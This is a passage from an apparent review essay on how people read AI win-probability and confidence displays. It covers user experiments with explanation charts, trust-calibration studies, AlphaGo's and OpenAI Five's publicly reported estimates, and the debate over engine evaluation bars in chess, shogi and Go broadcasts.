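| None | 0.056 | 4.4 |
| Through-Time | 0.071 | 4.6 |
| On-the-Board | 0.053 | 4.2 |
| Best-to-Worst | 0.077 | 3.9 |
| Through-Time and On-the-Board | 0.054 | 4.3 |
| Through-Time and Best-to-Worst | 0.065 | 4.2 |
| On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst | 0.067 | 5.9 |
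| All three | 0.070 | 4.1 |

Of the eight groups, the one without charts had the third-lowest loss in value and the sixth-lowest loss in rank. The results therefore provide no evidence that the charts helped people predict the agent's moves, but the groups, with only about 11 people each, were too small to rule out a benefit.

The two measures differ most for the group with only the Best-to-Worst chart, which had the lowest loss in rank and the highest loss in value. Most of its loss in value came from the fourth prediction, where the agent had a winning move and every other square scored far lower. In such a small group, one or two people who overlook a win can raise the average loss considerably.

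The only statistically significant result was that people with the On-the-Board and Best-to-Worst charts did worse on the first prediction. They chose squares an average of 15.4 places below the agent's move, compared with 10.6 for people without charts. The eight groups differed (p = 0.042), but the difference disappeared when the researchers left this group out. This is weak evidence that the pair of charts misleads people. If the researchers ran the same test on all four predictions and the charts had no effect, there would be about a 19% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05.

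The experiment had other weaknesses that could hide a real benefit. Koujalgi and colleagues could not tell whether participants looked at the charts. Pay didn't depend on performance, and some participants seem to have stopped reasoning about the agent because they thought it was behaving randomly. Each person also made only four predictions, one of which was so easy that almost everyone got it right.

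### Showing the exact percentages

Hamid and colleagues tested whether a clearer version of the same charts would help. A team of AI practitioners had made 13 changes to the display after reviewing it with GenderMag, a method for finding features that put off people with particular ways of solving problems. Hamid and colleagues recruited 69 people who had never taken an AI course and randomly assigned whole sessions of two to six people to a version. The original was used by 34 people and the redesign by 35.

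In the original version, participants could judge the score of a square only from the height of a small mark on a chart. In the redesign, they could point at a mark to see the exact percentages for a win, a loss and a draw. The redesign also listed the agent's top five squares from its most recent decision, with the score and all three percentages for each. Other changes included instructions, clearer labels and colours, and a log of the moves. Hamid and colleagues tested all the changes together, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of showing percentages. Both groups had all three charts, so it also can't show whether having the charts is better than having none.

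Each session lasted two hours and began with a 25-minute tutorial. Participants then watched three games and made 17 predictions, giving their reasons and their confidence each time. After the agent moved, they said whether they saw a flaw in its reasoning and what they would change.

#### Understanding improved, but perhaps only slightly

To score understanding, the researchers sorted what people wrote into types of statement, and the agent's creator decided how many points each type was worth. People gained 15 points each time they said that the agent ignored its opponent's moves, and 11 each time they said that it had missed a win or a necessary block. They lost 5 points each time they called the agent random, and 15 each time they said that it was learning.

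The average score was 129.1 with the redesign and 109.1 with the original, a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations. The p-value was 0.049 in a one-tailed test, which assumes that the redesign could only help. A two-tailed test, which also allows for harm, would give about 0.10. The improvement is therefore plausible but not firmly established.

The groups differed significantly in how often they made three types of statement. People with the redesign were more likely to say, correctly, that the agent picked high-scoring squares and that it did not take the opponent's moves into account. They were less likely to call it random or illogical. The first difference may be due to the exact percentages, which make it easy to see that the chosen square had a high score. One participant also used the percentages to question an estimate, and could not understand why a square that seemed to win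 didn't have a win probability of 100%.

Hamid and colleagues find further support for the redesign in a comparison within the group that used it. The 27 people who mentioned the exact percentages or the top-five list averaged 143.7 points, and the other 8 averaged 79.8. But people chose whether to mention these features. Those who wrote more or paid more attention would probably have mentioned them more often and scored higher, even if the features didn't help them.

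#### Naming flaws

The scoring system gave points for three types of flaw: a wrong score for a particular square, a choice that didn't follow the agent's own scores, and a missed win or block. The redesign did not significantly change how many people named any of these. It did make people more likely to say that the agent neglected its opponent. The researchers classed this as a description of the agent's behaviour, but it is also a serious weakness in its play.

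These results don't show how often people named real flaws. Someone who said that a particular square's score was wrong earned 7 points, and the category's definition did not require them to be right. Unlike Khanna and colleagues, Hamid and colleagues had no list of true errors to check the reports against. A display that led people to report more errors that weren't there could therefore have raised their scores for understanding.

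#### Prediction did not improve

People with the redesign predicted slightly worse, if anything, with an average error of 0.126 compared with 0.113 for people with the original. The difference is equivalent to about 0.7 percentage points of win probability and was not significant (p = 0.089). The test also appears to treat each person's 17 predictions as if they came from different people, which can overstate the evidence for a difference.

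The researchers used the absolute value of the loss so that positive and negative losses would not cancel out. A loss is negative when a participant predicts a square that the agent scored higher than the one it played, which can happen because the agent doesn't always play its highest-scoring square. With absolute values, predicting a square scored 0.05 higher than the agent's actual move counts as the same error as predicting one scored 0.05 lower.

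The top-five list seems to have both helped and hurt. It showed the agent's scores from before the opponent's latest reply, so it was useful only if that reply had not changed much. Before move 6 of the second game, the square D3 looked attractive but was not on the list. Nine of the 34 people with the original display predicted that the agent would play there, compared with 3 of the 35 with the redesign. D3 was a losing move, and the agent played D4. The list did not contain D4 either, so it helped people rule out D3 but not find the correct move.

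At move 9 of the first game, the list was more harmful. It gave the agent's previous favourite, E3, a 69% chance of winning, and the other four squares between 61% and 63%. The agent then played F3, which was not on the list. With the original display, 20 of 34 people predicted this move, compared with only 8 of 35 with the redesign. A gap this large would rarely arise by chance in a single comparison, but the researchers picked it from 17 after seeing the results. The percentages may have accurately shown what the agent estimated one move earlier, but people used them to predict its move in a position that had since changed.

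#### A different agent in the second game

Hamid and colleagues discovered that the agent's noise level was the same in games 1 and 3 but different in game 2. They discarded participants' final descriptions of how the agent worked, because participants would have been describing two agents as if they were one. The agent's creator thought the change had little effect on its behaviour.

The researchers kept the predictions and the comments on individual games. If the noise changed how the agent played, people who had learned its habits in the first game would have been partly misled in the second. That could have lowered both groups' accuracy and made any benefit of the redesign harder to detect. But it doesn't easily explain why one group did worse than the other, since both watched the same games.

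### What the finer measure added

*Loss in Value*, a 2025 workshop report by Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, looks more closely at the predictions of the same 69 people, so it is not an independent replication. Hamid and colleagues argue that loss in value reveals differences that right-or-wrong scoring hides. It showed visible differences between the two versions of the display for 6 of the 17 predictions, while right-or-wrong scoring showed them for only one. In three of the six, the game had continued much as before and the top-five list was a good guide. In the other three, the latest move had made the list obsolete.

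The contrast between the measures may be smaller than the report suggests. It counts move 9 of the first game among the differences that right-or-wrong scoring missed, but 59% of one group correctly predicted F3, compared with 23% of the other, which is a large difference in right answers alone. The researchers also identified the six predictions by looking at graphs, without testing each one, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

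The closer analysis did find that women predicted the agent's moves significantly better than men with both versions. In the 2024 results, women who used the original display scored lower than men for understanding. The women's average rose significantly with the redesign, from 99.1 to 127.5, while the men's increase was not significant. So with the original display, women predicted the agent's moves better than men even though they described the agent less well. The two tests evidently measure different abilities, and people may score higher on the writing test partly by saying more.

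Someone who understands the agent's general approach may still be unable to predict its moves. They may know that it prefers high-scoring squares without knowing which square will score highest after the opponent replies. To work that out, they would need to reproduce how the evaluation function scores positions, and the display shows only the resulting scores. Hamid and colleagues similarly distinguish knowing what the agent considered from knowing how it reached its decision.

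They also point out that the participants' predictions had no effect on the game, and cite earlier work in which performance on similar artificial tasks did not predict how well people made real decisions with an AI's help. How well someone predicts an agent's moves may therefore not show how well they can judge when to follow it and when to overrule it.

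## Experiments on whether people rely on a displayed probability

Participants in the prediction experiments lost nothing when they wrongly predicted the agent's next move. Relying on an agent means acting on its judgement, either by accepting its move instead of overriding it or by handing over control.

Searches of chess research up to October 2026 found no experiment in which some people saw a program's win probability, others did not, and researchers compared how much the two groups trusted or followed the program. The searches did not cover Go, Connect Four or poker, so such an experiment may exist for those games. The nearest evidence comes from chess experiments in which people saw recommended moves without a percentage, and from experiments outside games in which people saw how confident a program was in its answers.

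### Chess advice without a percentage

In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance* (2020), Das and Chernova had 60 non-expert players practise chess endgames on three consecutive days. Each day they played three games without help, three with whatever help their group received, and three more without help. They played against Stockfish from positions they could win in at most four moves.

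One group got no help, and another saw the engine's best move highlighted on the board. A third also saw a written reason drawn from Stockfish's evaluation function, such as king safety. For the fourth group, the researchers extended these reasons so that they could also mention captures, checks and approaching checkmates.

In the games without help, people who had practised with only the highlighted move did not do significantly better than people who had practised alone. The group given the fullest reasons won significantly more than either group. It did not differ significantly in results from the group given only Stockfish's reasons, but its members were more convinced on the second and third days that they had improved. With about 15 people per group, the experiment could have missed moderate differences.

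In this experiment on learning, Das and Chernova measured game results, move quality and self-rated improvement, but not trust or how often people followed the highlighted move. All the advice came from an engine far stronger than the participants, so they had no bad advice to reject. A win probability would have given them little help in deciding when to follow the advice, because the figure beside the recommended move would have stayed near 100% as long as they kept a winning position.

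A later chess experiment has a similar gap. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes recommending the best move in simple puzzles, along with a useful explanation, an empty one or none, so again all the recommended moves were good.

A better format for studying reliance is hand-and-brain chess, in which one partner names a type of piece and the other chooses a move with it. *Behavioral Insights from Human-AI Collaboration Within Hand-and-Brain Chess* describes a version in which people choose on every move which job to give their AI partner. Experimenters could show the AI's win probability to half the players and see whether people gave the AI more control when it played well or merely when their team was winning.

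Expertise also affects whether people take advice. *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI* (Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf, 2022) reports an online experiment in which people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI decision aid less. That could be good judgement or overconfidence. MeriTalk's *When the Stakes Are High Will People Trust AI* reports a game experiment by the US Army Research Laboratory with several AI advisers, one of which always recommended the best action. Players went against the advice in two-thirds of their decisions, however many errors the adviser made, so their trust was poorly calibrated.

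### Accurate confidence scores

A confidence score is a program's estimate of the chance that its answer is right. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested whether such scores help people decide when to rely on a program. In the experiment, 72 people judged from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In each of 40 cases, they gave their own answer and then chose between it and the program's. They earned 5 cents if their final answer was correct and lost 2 cents if it was wrong. Half of them saw the program's confidence score, expressed as how many times out of ten it was right on similar cases. The scores were well calibrated.

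People who saw the program's confidence scores relied on it much more when its confidence was above 80%, while people without the scores relied on it about equally often whatever its confidence. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to hand over the case without seeing the program's answer. The scores therefore improved trust calibration, but they did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final answers.

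This is because the participants were less accurate than the program at every level of its confidence. Overall, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the program. When two parties disagree on a yes-or-no question, exactly one is right, so the more accurate party is right in more of the disagreements. Even when the program was only 55% confident, people would on average have done better to accept its answer. When its confidence was high, they mostly agreed with it already, so trusting it more changed few of their answers.

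A club player using a chess engine is in a more extreme version of this situation. Even the engine's least certain recommendation is usually better than the player's own choice, so a display that encourages the player to override the engine is likely to make their play worse.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that scores might improve decisions when people have information the program lacks. They gave some participants the most informative attribute, the marital status of the person in each case, and withheld it from the program, but this made no significant difference. Human players do have knowledge about circular groups that KataGo lacks, but its estimate typically fell too late for them to use it to decide when to take over.

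### Scores that are too high or too low

In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (2024), Li, Yang and colleagues tested how inaccurate confidence scores affect people who use an AI's advice. Participants decided whether each photograph showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They then saw the AI's answer with a confidence score, given as a percentage, and could change their own answer. The AI was right 70% of the time in all three groups, but its average confidence score was 60% in the first, 70% in the second and 80% in the third.

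The first experiment assigned 126 people to these groups without telling them whether the scores were accurate. The second did the same with another 126, but told them whether their AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident. During ten practice tasks, these people also learned whether each of their final answers was right, and afterwards how accurate the AI had been. Everyone then did 30 tasks without feedback. In the table, misuse means adopting wrong advice and disuse means rejecting correct advice:

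| Average score shown | Advice adopted | Misuse rate | Disuse rate | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60%, not told | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 points |
| 70%, not told | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 points |
| 80%, not told | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 points |
| 60%, told | 44.9% | 32.1% | 80.3% | 7.0 points |
| 70%, told | 58.8% | 29.1% | 72.7% | 12.5 points |
| 80%, told | 46.1% | 31.6% | 80.4% | 8.0 points |

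The rates evidently have different denominators, since people can't reject 73% of correct advice and adopt only 28% of wrong advice while adopting 57% of all advice. They are useful for comparing groups, but not columns.

Among people who were not told, scores that were too high increased misuse, and scores that were too low increased disuse. Both reduced the gain in accuracy by roughly 5 points. Only 11 of the 42 people with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and 12 of the 42 with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident.

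Once people were told about the problem, about three quarters identified it. With the overconfident AI, misuse fell by about 10 points, but disuse rose by 7, and accuracy did not improve significantly (p = 0.62). With the underconfident AI, none of the four measures changed significantly. If people had only adjusted the scores by 10 points, they should have behaved much like the group with accurate scores. But they also lost trust in the AI's answers, which were as accurate as before.

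The wording of the warning may have contributed. It illustrated overconfidence with an AI that reports 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time, a gap twice the real one. Li and colleagues gave the warning and the feedback together, so the effect of each is unknown, and they did not randomly assign people between the two experiments. Neither experiment had a group without scores, so the results can't show whether an inaccurate score is worse than none.

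In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) report a larger effect. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, with advice from an AI that was right on half of them and labelled its confidence high, medium or low. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points when the label matched the answer's correctness, but by only 2 points when it did not.

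Fregosi and colleagues define calibration case by case. They call a label calibrated if the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence, and miscalibrated otherwise. Under the usual definition, a program that gives every answer 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but under theirs, one in five of those answers would count as miscalibrated. The experiment therefore compares labels that point people towards the right decision with labels that point them away from it. It shows that people follow the labels, but not how much they would gain if a program's scores became calibrated in the usual sense.

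In this experiment, low confidence was very effective at making people reject good advice. When participants started with a wrong answer and the AI offered the correct one with low confidence, they kept their own answer much more often than they switched. When they started with the correct answer and the AI offered a wrong one with high confidence, they still kept their own more often than not, though high-confidence advice misled them more often than low-confidence advice did.

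### Why a win probability is not a confidence score

A win probability describes the player's prospects after a move, so even the best move on the board may have a win probability of 20%. A confidence score of 20%, by contrast, means that the program's answer is probably wrong. How confident someone should be in a recommended move depends mainly on the gap between its win probability and those of the alternatives, and on how accurate the estimates are.

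Suppose a program rates its preferred move at 20% and another at 15%, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5 points. The error in the difference between the two estimates then has a standard deviation of about 7 points, the square root of 5² + 5². If nothing else is known about the moves, the preferred one has about a 76% chance of being better. With errors of the same size, the chance is also about 76% for two moves rated at 95% and 90%, even though the number displayed beside the preferred move is now 95% instead of 20%.

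If people treat win probabilities as they treated the confidence scores, they will follow a program too readily when it is winning and too reluctantly when it is losing. This is an inference that the experiments did not test. If it is right, even a perfectly calibrated win probability could make people worse at judging when to rely on the program. Showing how much worse the player's own choice is than the recommended move would be closer to what the player needs to know.

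Inaccurate scores are probably hard to notice in games too, and may be even harder to notice there. If a display shows 80% when the true chance is 70%, the player should win about 59 of 84 separate games instead of the 67 that the display implies, a shortfall of only two standard deviations. Someone who plays a few games a week would need months to notice, even if they kept a record.

A general warning that KataGo is overconfident could also make people reject its good advice in ordinary positions, where its estimates are usually reliable. A warning only about circular groups should do less harm, but it would not help with KataGo's other weaknesses.

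Unlike an answer of "Chicago" for a photograph, which is right or wrong whoever gives it, a strong chess move may require precise follow-up moves. *Chess variation entropy and engine relevance for humans* (2025) argues that engine evaluations often have limited practical value because most players can't work out the recommended sequences. Someone who accepts a sound move with a displayed win probability of 80% and then loses may therefore blame the advice, even though the mistake came later.

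### Finding the decision that lost the game

People may misplace blame in this way whenever a result comes only after a series of decisions. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval strategy game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. Once a minute, for up to seven minutes, the player decides how many of their five aircraft should defend their own carrier and how many should attack the enemy's. One AI adviser recommends a number for defence, and another recommends a number for attack. The final score depends on the damage to the two carriers.

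Parakh and Feigh analysed six games by each of 26 people. The timing of the defence mattered most, and players scored best when they sent defenders late and a few at a time. The defence adviser recommended sending them immediately and together, so players could improve by overriding it. But after bad results, many players who had attacked early kept their defence the same and began to attack later, which had less effect on the score. They were less likely to make this change after good results. The researchers conclude that people often failed to identify which decision caused the bad result and blamed the wrong adviser.

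That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The researchers inferred what participants blamed from how those participants played the next game, and did not analyse the questionnaires in which participants described the advisers' mistakes. The games also varied in difficulty, so some bad scores may have come from a stronger enemy rather than a bad decision. The researchers judged errors against a sequence of recommendations from games the AI played alone. Some participants never saw those recommendations because their own choices had led to different positions.

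Half of the participants saw a confidence score with each recommendation, but Parakh and Feigh combined the two groups and reported no comparison between them. The score reflected how strongly the adviser's learned policy favoured the recommended action, not the probability of winning. The adviser might give two equally good actions 50% each, even if both were certain to win.

An earlier plan for the study, *Using Mental Models to Understand the Effect of AI Transparency on Trust* by Parakh, Bowers and Feigh, proposed counting reliance as correct when people accept high-confidence advice and reject low-confidence advice. This works only if the confidence scores are accurate, because the measure also counts following confident but wrong advice as correct, even though doing so makes the person play worse.

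None of these experiments tested whether a running estimate of the chance of winning would have helped the players, but there is a reasonable argument that it would. A player who sees only the final score may have to search up to seven rounds of decisions for a mistake. If the display stays near 60% for three minutes and falls to 35% after the fourth decision, the player knows to check that decision first. To learn whether the defence or the attack was at fault, they would also need estimates for the alternatives, such as 58% if they had held back two defenders.

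Chess players already have something similar. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) describes how Lichess lets people replay a finished game and see how much advantage they gained or lost with each move. But an outside engine, Stockfish, computes those estimates.

In the naval game, the obvious source for such a display would be the critics used in training the advisers. Each adviser learned with its own critic, a second network that took the whole game as input and estimated the expected score from each position. The critics learned alongside advisers that favoured the wrong defensive timing, and in a simulation that did not fully match the real game. They might therefore have rated an immediate defence as sound, and the estimate might have fallen only when the player ran short of aircraft several minutes later. A player who trusted the display would then have blamed a later decision and kept following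 the defence adviser.

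## Displays in public matches and broadcasts

The win-probability estimate of DeepMind's AlphaGo fell late in this way in March 2016, during a public game of Go that it lost to the South Korean professional Lee Sedol. Public matches and broadcasts can show that an estimate failed and how people responded, but not how often estimates fail, because reporters and fans write about the surprising games and skip the rest.

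### AlphaGo's fourth game against Lee Sedol

AlphaGo had already won the first three games of a five-game match. In the fourth, on 13 March, Lee played White and so made the even-numbered moves. AlphaGo held a strong position for the first half of the game, according to Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, an account of the match by DeepMind's chief executive. The game then turned within a few moves:

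- **Move 78:** Lee made a move that the commentator Michael Redmond, himself a professional of the highest rank, called "really brilliant".
- **Move 79:** AlphaGo replied with a mistake. Its evaluation function put its chance of winning at about 70%.
- **Move 87:** The estimate "dived".
- **Move 180:** Lee made the last move of the game, and AlphaGo resigned.

NPR's *After Three Losses, Master Go Player Scores a Win Against Computer* (2016) quotes the Twitter posts in which Hassabis reported the 70% and the timing of the fall. He gave no figure for the size of the fall. He also said that the 70% was the output of the value network, AlphaGo's evaluation function, so the estimate after search may have been different.

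During the game, Hassabis wrote that AlphaGo "got confused on move 87", as 9to5Google's *Lee Sedol scores his first win against Google DeepMind’s AlphaGo* reports. He later put the mistake at move 79. Few people knew the program better, yet he first placed the mistake where its estimated win probability fell, which was eight moves too late and after AlphaGo had made three other moves. After the game, DeepMind still could not explain the mistake. "We're not sure what happened yet," Hassabis said, according to Inverse's *Why Lee Sedol Finally Beat Google's AlphaGo at Go*.

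A single loss does not prove that AlphaGo's 70% estimate was wrong. The estimate may have been fair before AlphaGo replied to Lee's move, if a better reply would have kept its advantage. But if that reply, move 79, was the decisive mistake, as Hassabis concluded, the estimate was too high from then until it fell.

Hassabis wrote "We are in trouble now" during the game, so he evidently knew that the estimate had fallen. Nothing in these accounts suggests that Lee or the audience could see it. In the fifth game, commentators went back and forth about who was ahead, which would be odd if they could see AlphaGo's estimate. If the broadcast had shown the estimate in the fourth game, viewers would have seen AlphaGo at about 70% just after Lee played the move that turned the game, and might have concluded that the move had failed.

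### OpenAI Five's announcements

OpenAI showed the public a program's own estimate of its chance of winning. The program, OpenAI Five, played Dota 2, a video game in which two teams of five characters, called heroes, try to destroy each other's base. Before the game, the teams choose their heroes in a draft. In late June 2018, OpenAI added a win-probability output to the network to see what the program was predicting (OpenAI, 2018). The developers then realised that they could use it for the draft. They had the network estimate its chance of winning each of 11 million possible matchups from the first frame of the game, and wrote a tree search to pick the best heroes.

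On 5 August 2018, OpenAI Five played three games against a team of very strong players, four of whom had played professionally. A live audience and about 100,000 people online watched.

| Game | Who chose OpenAI Five's heroes | Estimate before play | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | OpenAI Five | 95% | Won in about 22 minutes |
| 2 | OpenAI Five | 76.2% | Won in about 25 minutes |
| 3 | The audience, which picked a bad lineup on purpose | 2.9% | Lost in about 36 minutes |

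OpenAI Five posted its win-probability estimate in the game's public chat, where the opposing players could see it too, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI's bot handily beat a team of professional Dota players*. In the second draft, the audience also saw which heroes the program predicted the humans would choose, with a percentage for each. PC Gamer's *How the OpenAI Five tore apart a team of Dota 2 pros* reports that the estimate for the second game rose from 76% to 92% after a strong opening. In the third game, it climbed to 17% before OpenAI Five lost.

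The side favored by the estimate won each of the three games. If the estimates were exactly right, the chance of this was 0.95 × 0.762 × 0.971, or about 70%, compared with 12.5% if each game were a coin toss. But estimates of 99%, 99% and 1% would have fitted the results even better, so three games can't show whether the figures were calibrated. The third game is also a weak test, because the audience had chosen the heroes to make OpenAI Five lose.

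In the first game, human observers thought the draft was about even, but OpenAI Five estimated its chance of winning at 95%. Both could have been right, because the network probably learned its estimate from games against itself. In that case, 95% was the chance of winning if both teams played like OpenAI Five, and the same heroes could still be evenly matched when humans played them. OpenAI Five's easy win fits its estimate, but it also fits an even draft after which OpenAI Five played much better.

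Later that month, OpenAI Five lost two games to stronger professional teams at The International, the game's main tournament. OpenAI's *The International 2018* (2018) describes the program as having "a good chance of winning" for the first 20 to 35 minutes of both games. It gives no percentages, so nobody can use these losses to check the estimates.

In a later match against OG, the world champions, OpenAI Five displayed a message in the middle of the first game putting its chance of winning above 95%. The crowd laughed. According to the web article *The OpenAI Five*, one announcer called it an even game "from our human perspective", and his partner agreed. OpenAI Five won that game and the next. The announcers did not simply defer to the number, but the message gave no reasons, so they had no way of working out why the program's estimate differed from theirs. The article quotes the reactions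 of the crowd and announcers but not those of the OG players, who may have played differently after reading the message.

### Percentages on chess, shogi and Go broadcasts

When people play each other, broadcasters show an estimate from an engine that isn't playing. Chess streams usually show it as an evaluation bar, a strip beside the board whose white and black parts change size with the engine's score. Japanese broadcasters show win percentages for shogi, a relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board as their own.

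Live shogi estimates began before programs had overtaken the best professionals. In *Evaluation of Real-time Commentary Generated by Computer Shogi Program*, Kaneko describes a system that posted a program's assessments of professional games on Twitter as they were played. Over 27 games, the program predicted more than half of the professionals' moves, its assessments broadly matched the course of play, and users responded well. This was the closest thing to a study of viewers found in searches up to October 2026, but it did not test whether people who followed the assessments judged the games better than people who didn't.

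By 2023, Japan's public broadcaster NHK was converting engine scores into a win percentage for each player. In *将棋AI* ("Shogi AI"), a column for cable-television engineers, 上山 (2023) explains that broadcasters run the engines on powerful computers, though anyone can run similar software free, but more slowly, on a cheap laptop. Shogi's professional bodies and the newspapers Asahi and Mainichi use the engine Kristallweizen for their streams, according to *将棋AIの進化と最前線* ("The evolution and frontier of shogi AI"), a talk by the shogi-engine developers 芝 and 野田. In Go, gowan mentions in the forum thread *Japanese title match streaming* that the official stream of a Meijin title match, one of Japan's most important Go contests, included a running AI assessment.

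An engine's estimate changes as it searches, so it depends on computing power and time. A viewer who sees only a percentage can't tell whether the engine has searched the position for two seconds or two minutes. If a player makes a strong move that the engine has not yet searched deeply, the player's displayed win probability may fall at first and then recover before anyone moves again. A viewer who looked away before the recovery would think the move was a mistake.

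#### Who wants them, and who does not

Supporters argue that the display makes the game watchable for people who couldn't otherwise tell who is ahead. Next Level Chess, a chess-improvement blog, notes that a larger audience includes more inexperienced viewers, who can't follow a grandmaster's explanation of a surprise move seven moves ahead. The bar gives them a quick score when they tune in. *Headphones, 'Play Along', Festival Zone*, an Indian Express article on the 2026 Global Chess League in Bengaluru, quotes a 69-year-old man who runs a chess academy as saying that live engines and commentary let him "get the true feel of speed chess". A woman there who was new to chess credited the commentators she heard through headphones. Neither testimonial shows that an estimate alone helps a beginner.

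Opponents mostly complain that the display spoils the experience. *The case against using computer chess engines during games on stream*, a viewer's complaint, questions the point of commentary when the evaluation is already known and says the bar removes the suspense. In *The Great Eval Bar Debate*, saychessclassical partly blames presentation. Chess.com's announcers use the bar's swings to create drama, in the style of American sports coverage, whereas the older Chess24 broadcasts left more room for slow analysis. After the two companies merged, viewers had fewer styles to choose from, so on this view removing the bar would not bring back what its critics miss.

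Some broadcasters limit the engine's role instead. A viewer in the forum discussion of *The Great Eval Bar Debate* thought that commentators for FIDE, the international chess federation, could always see the bar but not the engine's moves, and preferred the Lichess commentators, who consulted it only occasionally. Commentators who see only the bar know that the evaluation has changed but have to work out why, which may lead them to explain more.

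In 2026, a Japanese Go and shogi channel was still deciding how much AI evaluation to show. At its programme council meeting on 30 March, one member objected that people treat the AI's evaluation like an "almighty god", although viewers are moved by people competing with their own abilities. The member suggested providing a way to switch the display off. But a council member also suggested adding an AI display to a shogi game in which one player had much more thinking time, to show what difference the extra time had made. The speakers are unnamed in the minutes, 囲碁・将棋チャンネル's *番組審議会資料* (2026) ("Programme council materials"), though the council included a professional Go player and the president of the Japan Shogi Association. The channel replied that the growing number of fans who mainly watch shogi want evaluations and candidate moves, while long-standing fans say they are unnecessary, and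 it called finding the right amount "our challenge".

In Go, the percentages also often reach 99 to 1 late in a game even when the margin is small, and a council member said that this makes people lose interest. The figure can be accurate, because a strong program almost never loses a small lead once few points are left to fight over. But it doesn't show viewers how small the lead is. Displaying the expected margin in points, which KataGo also estimates, would show them that the game is close. The channel promised to look at how it presents these figures but announced no specific change.

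### What viewers read into a swing

In *The evaluation bar in the Speed Chess Championship streams*, a viewer complains that a bold knight move by Ding Liren, a leading Chinese grandmaster, lost its impact because of "an unimpressed eval bar". The viewer argues that without the bar, people could have admired the attempt and tried to work out the idea, instead of learning immediately that the move "doesn't amount to anything".

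A viewer who concludes from the bar that a move was poor is probably right if the bar fell sharply. If the bar stayed where it was, the viewer has misread it, because even a brilliant move should not raise a good engine's estimate. If Ding's move kept the position at 50% and the display also showed that every alternative dropped to 20%, viewers would see how much the move had achieved.

When the display swings sharply, viewers can easily mistake a sensible move for a blunder. Suppose White is at 50% and makes a natural move, but the engine finds that Black can now win with five exact moves in a row. White's figure drops to almost 0%. If Black has a 60% chance of finding each move, the chance of finding all five is about 8%. If any slip brings the game back to 50%, White's real prospects are about 46%. Black will probably miss the win, the bar will jump back, and the audience will see what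 look like two blunders in a row, though both players may have chosen the most sensible moves for a human.

Both moves were unsound, as the engine's evaluation showed, but the swings exaggerate how badly the players erred. Critics complain for this reason that evaluation bars make chess look easy, since viewers at home know that a winning move exists, while the player has to work out whether there is one and what it is. During the 2024 world championship match, LittleMissChess2001 therefore asked, in *Eval Bar World Championship 2024*, for a bar set to the players' strength, about 2700 instead of the engine's 3500. Another user replied that this is hard because engines calculate differently from people. An engine with its search cut short makes mistakes, but not necessarily where a grandmaster would.

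### Estimates fitted to human players

A different solution is to train the estimate on games between people and include their strength as an input. Ogawa and Ikeda (2021) did this for shogi in *Value Function for a more accurate representation of the game situation*. They note that commentators often say no human could play the move an engine recommends, and that the percentage on the screen depends on the same moves. They trained a neural network to predict the winner from the position and the players' average rating, using about 6.9 million positions from games on an online shogi site between players with nearly equal ratings.

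In one position, the strong engine Suisho 4 searched a billion positions and gave the first player a score equivalent to an 89% chance of winning. The new network put that chance at 23% for two players rated 1850. To check, Ogawa and Ikeda had a weakened engine of about that strength play the position out against itself 100 times, and the first player won 35 games. In a second position, Suisho 4's figure was 78% and the network's was 43%, and the first player won 50 of 100 games.

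The network was much closer both times, but the researchers reported only two positions, and 35 wins would be surprisingly many if the 23% estimate were exactly right. The weakened engine also finds every forced checkmate within its reach, while people often miss them, so its results may differ from those of human players rated 1850.

The test on about 760,000 other positions was less encouraging. A network given the players' ratings predicted the winner in 70.05% of positions, compared with 70.00% for one without them. The gap was larger between moves 170 and 199, at 79.6% against 78.5%, because a single difficult move more often decides the result late in the game. Ogawa and Ikeda suggest that ratings add little because the players' strength is already apparent from the position, as beginners reach positions that experts would not. Both networks were trained on human games, so the test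 doesn't measure how much better they predict than an ordinary engine.

The players' ratings made a large difference to the prediction in some positions. In one, a player in check could survive only by defending accurately. The network gave that player a 35% chance of winning if both players were rated 500 and 63% if both were rated 1850. An ordinary engine display shows the same number for both games. In later work, Ogawa, Hsueh and Ikeda also argue that spectators and students would benefit from knowing people's likely moves and win rates, but they say many challenges remain in predicting those win rates.

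Fitted estimates are better suited to predicting a result than to checking whether a move was sound. Suppose a player rated 1850 sacrifices a piece to reach the position that Suisho 4 puts at 89%. The sacrifice may be the best move on the board, yet a fitted display would show 23% and make it look like a blunder. The player might still be wiser to choose something simpler, since, as Ogawa and Ikeda point out, amateurs with little time often win more from a slightly worse position where a few mistakes do less harm. A broadcaster could show both figures, and viewers could tell from a large difference that the engine's assessment depends on moves the players may not find.

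FIDE adopted a related idea for its broadcast of the 2026 world championship match between Gukesh and Sindarov. The Indian grandmaster Vidit Gujrathi built a "predictor" that shows the move a player is likely to make and the percentage chance that they will choose it. He told The New Indian Express' *Chess World Championship* that he wanted to predict what a human would play "rather than just having engine lines". The percentage is not the chance of winning after the move, so it can be higher for a common mistake than for a brilliant defence. Next to an evaluation bar, the predictor could help viewers see that a winning move is hard to find, provided they don't confuse the two percentages.

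After the opening moves of the first game, the same broadcast also showed a panel with the results of 381 earlier games that had reached the same position: White had won 37%, Black had won 15%, and 48% were drawn. These figures come from completed games instead of an engine's assumptions, and they separate draws from wins, which a single percentage does not. However, the players in those games may have been much weaker than the two finalists, and no figures are available once the game reaches a position that nobody has played before.

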